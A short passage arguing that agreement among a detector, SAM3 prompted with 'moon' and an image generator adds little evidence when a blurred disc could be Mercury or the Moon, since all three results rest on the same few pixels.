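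A larger vocabulary doesn't help when a picture is so blurred that the disc in it could be either Mercury or the Moon. SAM3, prompted with "moon", could reasonably return the disc as a match, and a generator would produce another blurred disc. Their agreement with the detector would add almost no evidence, because all three results would be based on the same few pixels.
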